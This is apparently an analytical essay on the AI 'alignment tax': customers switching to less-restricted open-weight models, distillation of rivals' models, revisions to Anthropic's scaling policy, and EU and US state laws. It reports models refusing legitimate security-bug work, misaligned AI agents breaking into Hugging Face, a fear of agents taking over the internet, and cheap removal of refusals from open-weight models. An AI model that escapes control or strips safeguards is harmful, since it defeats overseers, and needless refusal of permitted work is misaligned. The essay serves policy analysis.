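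Sacks's main example came from one developer, who said K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) adds that the work reportedly cost $250, but that this is hard to compare with other models' costs without knowing exactly what K3 did.

The report is plausible. UK AISI and CAISI found K3 significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the newest leading models, so greater skill probably doesn't explain why it did the job. More likely, it accepted work that the others refused, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

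But one developer's experience can't show how much business American companies lose to refusals. The developer might have been able to use an American model through trusted access. K3 also cost about a third as much as Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE, and buyers could expect to run it on their own servers within days. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes K3's appeal to a combination of coding ability, open weights, low cost and few guardrails. Most customers who chose K3 to build websites would never have run into a cyber safeguard.

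### Training on a safer model's answers

A competitor can also benefit from another company's spending without copying its safeguards. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

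A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on another model's answers is appealing because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then use it repeatedly (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model.

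Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is certainly true of classifiers and account checks, but a student model could learn to refuse requests if its training examples included refusals.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took small models that already had safety training and taught them to follow ordinary, harmless instructions, using a larger model from the same family as the teacher. Google's Gemma student went from complying with 16% of harmful requests to 51% in one test, while its score for following instructions rose from 22 to 30. Meta's Llama student went from complying with 12% of harmful requests to 40% in a different test.

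The damage was usually smaller when the researchers left out the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's. The Gemma student then complied with only 19% of harmful requests, but its instruction score barely improved, to 24.

Distillation may not be the main cause of the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the Gemma model on the same instructions without a teacher, it complied with 53% of harmful requests, slightly more than when it learned from a teacher. Researchers have seen ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weaken refusals in a similar way. The distillation method also used the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which a company copying a hosted model would not usually have.

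Other kinds of safety can survive distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models produced more stereotypes than ordinary ones but leaked less private information. In one attack, the leak rate fell from 97% to 50%. A competitor that wanted a safe model could therefore probably copy some safety cheaply too, but Anthropic worries that competitors have little reason to want one.

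It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. China's commerce ministry rejected the claim, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that distillation helps but is far from the main reason.

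If distillation works well, a follower gains more from skipping safety because it can get some of the leader's ability for less money. But being first is also worth less if competitors can copy the result, so the leader has less reason to rush. The leader may also have less money for safety.

Competitors that distill other developers' models may still be penalized for it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Sanctions would discourage copying, but they wouldn't give a developer a reason to add safeguards to a model it had trained without copying.

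### Safety as a selling point

Some evidence suggests that safety doesn't have to drive away a company's customers. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without its training, though they were choosing a model that followed their intentions, not safeguards against misuse.

In the same posts that criticized American restrictions, Sacks called the leading closed labs "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". He was presumably referring to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both run strict safeguards. Their success suggests that safeguards don't drive most customers away, but it doesn't show that safeguards attract customers, because these companies also have some of the most capable models.

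Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explain that markets reward safer products when buyers can tell which ones are safer and care about the harm. For example, a bank can test whether a chatbot gives customers false information, but it has little reason to test whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

Failures can also hurt the developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Axios also quotes him as saying that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow a race in which the winner takes everything. This incident did slow a leading developer, at least for a while, though OpenAI was selling newer models by November. The length of the pause and the number of customers who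 left are unknown, so it is impossible to say whether the loss was large enough to change how much a company chooses to spend on safety.

Some of the damage from an accident also falls on careful competitors. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. If the public blames the whole industry, a developer that spent money on safety loses customers because of an accident at a rival that didn't. In the two-developer game, that part of the damage is a shared loss, which encourages safety much less than a private loss does.

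### Separating safety from price and quality

A provider could test how its safeguards affect customer spending by randomly assigning customers a stricter or looser filter for ordinary security work, giving them all the same model at the same price, and comparing their spending six months later. Because only the filter would differ, neither price nor model quality could explain a difference in spending.

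Outsiders could estimate how safety measures affect use by studying changes that providers make anyway. Suppose a provider tightens its hacking filter but keeps its price the same, and use then falls by 12% among security firms and 2% among marketing firms. The filter probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the fall among security firms, since a competitor's new model or lower price would usually have affected both groups. Outsiders could also compare companies approved for trusted access with similar ones still waiting for a decision.

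Researchers could test Sacks's example by giving K3 and several American models the same set of security bugs. They would run the American models once with ordinary safeguards and once with trusted access, and record refusals, successful fixes and cost separately. If the American models fixed as many bugs as K3 when they had trusted access, refusals would explain the gap under ordinary safeguards. If security firms with that access still chose K3, its price or open weights would be a more likely reason than refusals.

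Finding out whether safety attracts customers would require different data, because a model can refuse few requests and still be reliable. Researchers could track a company's sales after a public accident and compare them with those of rivals whose models and prices stayed the same. July 2026 would be a poor month to study because OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A customer who left OpenAI that week might have been worried about safety or might have found a cheaper model.

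## What avoidance does to voluntary safety commitments

A company that promises to hold back dangerous models until it can make them safe accepts an alignment tax of unknown size. It loses little by keeping that promise while rivals are far behind. Once customers can move to a competitor that made no such promise, or download a model without filters, the company loses more business by keeping its promise and prevents less harm.

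Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment on how it will manage catastrophic risks, eight times since 2023 and has published its reasons for the changes.

### How the promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made if-then promises. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

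Anthropic's safety policy had an exception from the start, and version 2 widened it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From version 2, published in October 2024, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

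Some changes were not driven by competition. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risk. The argument may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

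Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the implied pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights, for instance, moved from Anthropic's own promises to the recommendations.

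Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that were unrelated to rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies or governments to act. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that reaching the highest of RAND's security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Even a company with no competitors might therefore have had to rewrite part of the policy.

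The rewrite also changed what Anthropic does when it doesn't know how careful the other companies are. Under version 2, it started with strict safeguards and could loosen them if it learned that a rival was careless. Under version 3, it keeps its existing safeguards and promises stricter ones only if it has a clear lead or learns that its rivals are careful.

Suppose two equally careful companies know nothing about each other. If both follow the old rule, they both adopt the strict safeguards, but under the new rule neither has to, even though each would have adopted them if it had known about the other.

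### The three scenarios in the current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Will it delay its AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
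| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could add it for similar effort or cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A company loses most by paying the alignment tax in that situation, which may well be the current one. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else will soon catch up. The second promise requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If there were five, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for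 each, it would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of getting it for all five.

Anthropic can still choose to delay in other situations, as version 3.1 makes explicit, and it says it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. It did hold back new models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a company that delays by choice can later decide not to without breaking a promise.

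The first two promises also depend on what counts as "highly capable". Anthropic applies the term to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

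Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, which multiplies effective computing by nine. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company would need an 81-fold increase in one year to meet the test.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for unnamed future models. A day earlier, it had published its view that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, probably didn't meet the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic thinks it is about to have a highly capable model, so they can't tell whether either of the first two promises could soon apply.

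### Competitor clauses elsewhere

According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. By April 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made parts of their frameworks depend on what competitors do, ten months before Anthropic published version 3.0 of its own.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

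This resembles Anthropic's old rule, because OpenAI starts with the strict safeguards and needs evidence before it can loosen them. Having to announce the change also makes it harder to loosen them quietly. But having better safeguards than a careless developer is a weak minimum, since a company could cut its own substantially and still exceed a rival with almost none.

Google DeepMind's clause was broader than OpenAI's and didn't set similar conditions for relaxing safeguards. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

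Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return. The 2025 clauses came before version 3.0, so they can't be examples of this, but they suggest that several companies had separately concluded that they might not maintain their safety measures if others didn't.

OpenAI has also pledged to halt development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that several outside experts thought the break-in at Hugging Face might have crossed that level. OpenAI hadn't said whether it agreed. The company has a strong commercial reason to be slow in deciding whether its own model has reached that level.

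A developer with no framework, such as Z.ai when it released GLM-5.2, has no promises to weaken or for critics to quote. It can also release other developers from theirs. If it were about to produce a highly capable model and couldn't show that the model was safe, neither of Anthropic's first two promises would apply, even if every other company were careful.

### Whether paying alone makes things worse

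Anthropic's argument for conditional promises has three steps:

1. The risk to the world depends on every developer, so one company can't make it low by itself.
2. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace.
3. The careful company then loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest of the industry, which could leave the world less safe than if it had continued.

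The first step is clearly true, but it doesn't show that a company should keep going. The danger from a careless rival's AI adds to the danger from the company's own AI rather than replacing it. A company that pauses alone increases the total danger only if its pause adds more danger from the rival's AI than it removes from its own.

Suppose a careful company's next model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has an independent 10% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6%. If a pause lets the careful company cut its own risk to 1%, the combined risk falls as long as the rival's risk stays below about 12.7%. If the rival's risk rises to 12%, the combined risk is 12.9%, but if it rises to 15%, the combined risk is 15.9%, which is higher than it was without the pause.

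The case against pausing alone therefore depends on how much a pause would worsen a rival's behavior, and Anthropic gives no estimate of that in the policy. A pause could worsen it by giving the rival more customers and money, by removing an example the rival would have copied, or by leaving governments to hear less from a company that wants strict rules. But a rival that no longer has a competitor close behind it has less reason to rush.

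Open weights and safety stripping give a company a much better excuse to weaken its misuse safeguards than to do less alignment work. If criminals can already get the same help from an open-weight model, a company that drops its filter against that kind of misuse adds fairly little danger, because the filter was no longer stopping them. But if Anthropic's own AI might sabotage its training or escape, a rival having the same problem doesn't make Anthropic's AI any less dangerous.

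The claim that a company loses the ability to do safety research if it pauses seems stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A company that pauses still has its staff, computers and existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei himself calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well, so researchers could do a lot of useful work without a new one. After a year or two, falling revenue and outdated models could become serious problems. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident shows that a leading company can stop training for a time and remain a leading company, but it is weak evidence about a pause of a year or two.

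A company that stays at the front to keep its influence also helps set the pace of development. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead lets Anthropic pull others towards safer practices but also accelerates the field. Any company that believes it is the careful one can argue that it must keep going to preserve its influence, even if it is wrong about being careful.

Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen, so the argument is a forecast. Williams and Freund agree that the underlying problem is real and largely accept Anthropic's reasons, but they point out that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for regulation.

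### Which promises survived

Most of the promises Anthropic kept were ones it could afford to keep even if other developers didn't do the same. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, controls on trusted access and defenses against theft. It says it implemented these "at reasonable costs", and its newer classifiers add only about 1% to computing. Its promises to pause development and to protect against theft by governments, which could cost far more, became conditional or became recommendations. Anthropic also no longer promises that, once its AI can do an entry-level researcher's job, it will make a full case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

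But the ASL-3 protections weren't always cheap to run. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy, and the first published version increased computing by almost 24%. Having to meet the standard gave the company's engineers a reason to find a cheaper way to do it. A promise can lower the alignment tax in this way, so dropping promises about future safeguards may leave those safeguards expensive for longer.

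To keep pressure on Anthropic, Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at getting around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a goal can work without being binding, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

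Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would have burdened Anthropic fairly little, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals or requiring board approval before releasing especially capable models. Competition doesn't easily explain why the company left these out.

The other main addition was regular reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version.

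Reporting burdens a developer much less than a pause does, but it can help competitors. The evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

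The outside review was still useful. In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, which is its threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using figures from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

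Williams and Freund also see an advantage in having less at stake when a model crosses a threshold. Under the old policy, a company that admitted crossing one might have had to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop, so it had a reason to deny the crossing. Anthropic announced in November that it had crossed its research threshold, when crossing it no longer implied a pause. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because the announcement was in documents for investors, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading them.

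### Whether it was ever a commitment

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic after version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics complained that the company had let the pause look more binding than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, responds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar promises. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

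A promise that gives way to competition can still be a commitment, contrary to the harshest version of the criticism. People make real conditional promises all the time. An insurer that pays only after a fire is still bound to pay after one. The promise works because the insurer doesn't decide whether there has been a fire, and the customer can take it to court if it refuses to pay.

Anthropic's promise is much weaker on both counts. The company decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals are careful, and its board can change the policy. The main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation with staff, customers and the public.

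That penalty seems to have been enough when the safeguards were affordable, since Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections. It may be too small when keeping a promise costs much more. If breaking a promise would cost a company $500 million in lost customers and staff, it has a financial reason to keep a promise that costs $100 million but not one that costs $5 billion. More capable models may need more expensive safeguards and earn more money, so companies could have the least reason to keep these promises when safeguards are most needed.

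Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy. They concluded that a company should be honest about what it will do rather than leave in place a promise it would break. If they are right that a pause was unlikely, the change made the world less safe mainly by removing the small chance of one and the public attention that breaking the promise would have attracted.

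### Rushed developers and reluctant ones

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris gives two reasons a company might spend too little on safety. A "rushed reasonable developer" is as worried about the risks as safety researchers are but has a competitor close behind. A developer under "limited political will" cares much less about them and acts mainly when employees, governments or the public pressure it.

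Reducing the alignment tax reliably helps a rushed developer. Suppose the developer will accept a 10% slowdown for safety. Monitoring its AI agents would slow it down by 8% and prevent 30% of the risk, and restricting what the agents can reach would slow it down by 6% and prevent 20% of the remaining risk. Doing both would exceed its limit, so it chooses monitoring. If researchers halve both slowdowns, it can do both with a 7% slowdown and prevent 44% of the risk.

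A reluctant developer chooses whatever best satisfies the people pressuring it. If they want a published report, it will publish one, and halving the cost of monitoring may not change that. Lower costs still help a little, because cheaper demands are easier to win. But people have to know what to ask for and be able to check that the developer has done it.

Shlegeris describes an exception in which safety-minded employees who are hard to replace might persuade a company to give up a certain amount of speed, then choose the safety measures themselves. They would pick the measures that prevent the most risk for the speed lost, so methods that slow the company less would help almost as much as they help the rushed developer.

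Anthropic presents itself as a rushed developer, and its decision to delay work in November without waiting for its rivals supports that. It also left out promises that would have been easy to keep, which is evidence against this, though a company might do that to keep its options open. Most companies are probably a mixture, since their leaders, researchers and investors want different things.

The third promise in Anthropic's appendix requires the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could add it at similar cost. This promise is more useful when safeguards cost little. Research that lowers the cost of a safeguard could therefore spread it to a second company, even if the two don't trust each other enough to slow down together.

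### Asking everyone to pay

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were openly asking for a way to share the burden of slowing down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on July 28. Nolan reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

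In an open letter, frontier lab employees wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for slowing it together. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing it required very little sacrifice from the employees' companies. It is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down together, but weak evidence that their companies would make the sacrifices needed to use it.

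Anthropic has gone somewhat further. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the two-developer game, such an offer removes the danger of being the only one to slow down, but it works only if other companies make the same offer and there is some way to check that they keep it. A company may also fear that discussing a joint slowdown with rivals would break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear may discourage even cooperation that is clearly beneficial.

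Amodei set out a plan for shared payment in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents, as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. The plan has three steps:

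1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

As in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed unconditionally to the least burdensome step, the first, and made the other two depend on other companies joining. But the first step could make the others easier. To keep a promise that depends on its rivals' safeguards, a company has to know what those safeguards are. Evaluators who work inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were bearing the alignment tax. They could do this without revealing trade secrets, because a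 rival needs their conclusions more than their evidence.

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. This is the opposite of the copying that Williams and Freund feared, though the measure Altman matched was fairly inexpensive.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that the industry can restrain itself when its moral concerns conflict with its interests, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. The bank comparison does leave out the penalties: an evaluator can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, which may be enough to protect a promise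 that costs little to keep, but it can't make the company stop training a model worth billions of dollars.

Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. All six companies are American, so the Chinese developers of the most capable open-weight models made no commitments under it.

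## Laws and agreements that would make avoidance harder

A law can bind competitors that never made a safety promise and those that want to drop one. How much it helps depends on which developers it covers, how strict it is, and whether anyone can enforce it against a person with a downloaded model.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market under its own name) must document how the model works, inform companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties take staff time but do little to prevent misuse.

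The more expensive duties start with models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the law presumes pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. This lets the Commission cover a developer that needs less computing because it trains on the answers of a competitor's model.

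A developer can't escape the EU's systemic-risk duties by giving its model away. Models with a genuinely free license are exempt from most of the paperwork, but only if they don't pose a systemic risk. Being based outside the EU doesn't help much either, because a company that uploads a model for download in the EU counts as its provider under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

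A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a business then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that business becomes the provider. The duties don't apply to someone who downloads the model for private use, because that person isn't selling anything.

### One third of the original training

The Act does much less about people who modify a model after its release. The Commission generally treats them as providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training computing is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training data. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters, so to reach that threshold a modifier has to train on about a third as much data as the original developer did.

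Consider a model with 100 billion parameters that took 10^25 operations to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

original training data = 10^25 / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens

A third of that is about 5.6 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The table compares this with two kinds of tampering, assuming a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $4 an hour.

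| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training away refusals with 5,000 short examples | 1 million | 6 × 10^17 | 0.00002% | $2 |
| Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out | 305 million | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.005% | $500 |
| Reaching the threshold | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% | $9 million |

The 305 million tokens come from the attack O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models. Even that attack would have to be about 18,000 times longer to reach the threshold. Removing refusals by editing parameters directly may take almost no training compute.

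The Commission chose a high threshold to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. California legislators considered a similar threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set the threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations, for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

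The one-third figure is only a guide. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing every refusal from a very capable model could arguably meet that test, and it would cost a few dollars. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a court could interpret the law differently. But a lower threshold would be hard to enforce against the more than 1,000 accounts that 10a Labs found publishing models with their refusals removed.

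A more practical approach, which follows from the Commission's reasoning, is that the original developer's risk assessment should cover safety stripping. The Commission makes large modifiers responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the risks they create, but a developer can easily foresee safety stripping. The developer would then have to test a version of its model trained for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That would put the cost on the open-weight developer, who can still decide not to publish, rather than on a hobbyist whom regulators are unlikely to find.

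The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On August 24, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

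Enforcement of the EU AI Act is still limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its separate rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027. A provider can switch off a hosted model for European users, but an order restricting an open-weight model leaves existing copies in use.

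### California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act both rely mainly on disclosure. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California, that total includes later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties but must still report serious incidents.

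New York's AI safety law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the causes the law covers, including expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

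| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the main safety duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
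| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The reporting deadlines come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the state fines from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring the law closer to California's.

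New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

These laws make it harder for a large company to secretly cut back on safety. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar Illinois law, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But companies write their own frameworks, and a disclosure requirement alone doesn't stop them from including a competitor clause.

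The state fines are also small. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and the only penalty for dropping it is $1 million, a company saves $49 million by dropping it. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, so dropping the safeguard would lose money if the company expected to be caught.

California legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

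These laws barely restrict releasing a model's weights or removing its safeguards. A developer can publish the required documents and then publish the weights. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations faces the EU's systemic-risk duties but falls outside both state laws. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model at home has far less than $500 million in revenue, so the fullest duties can't apply to them.

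### Export controls on hosted models

In mid-2026, the US government restricted some of the most capable American models, which already had strict safeguards. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, which limit what American companies can supply to foreigners. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Nolan says the government acted with few rules and little transparency.

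Foreign open-weight models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, stayed available. A suspended model can't answer any request, so even customers who had rarely met a refusal had a reason to try an alternative. Anthropic lost sales, and its customers had to wait or switch.

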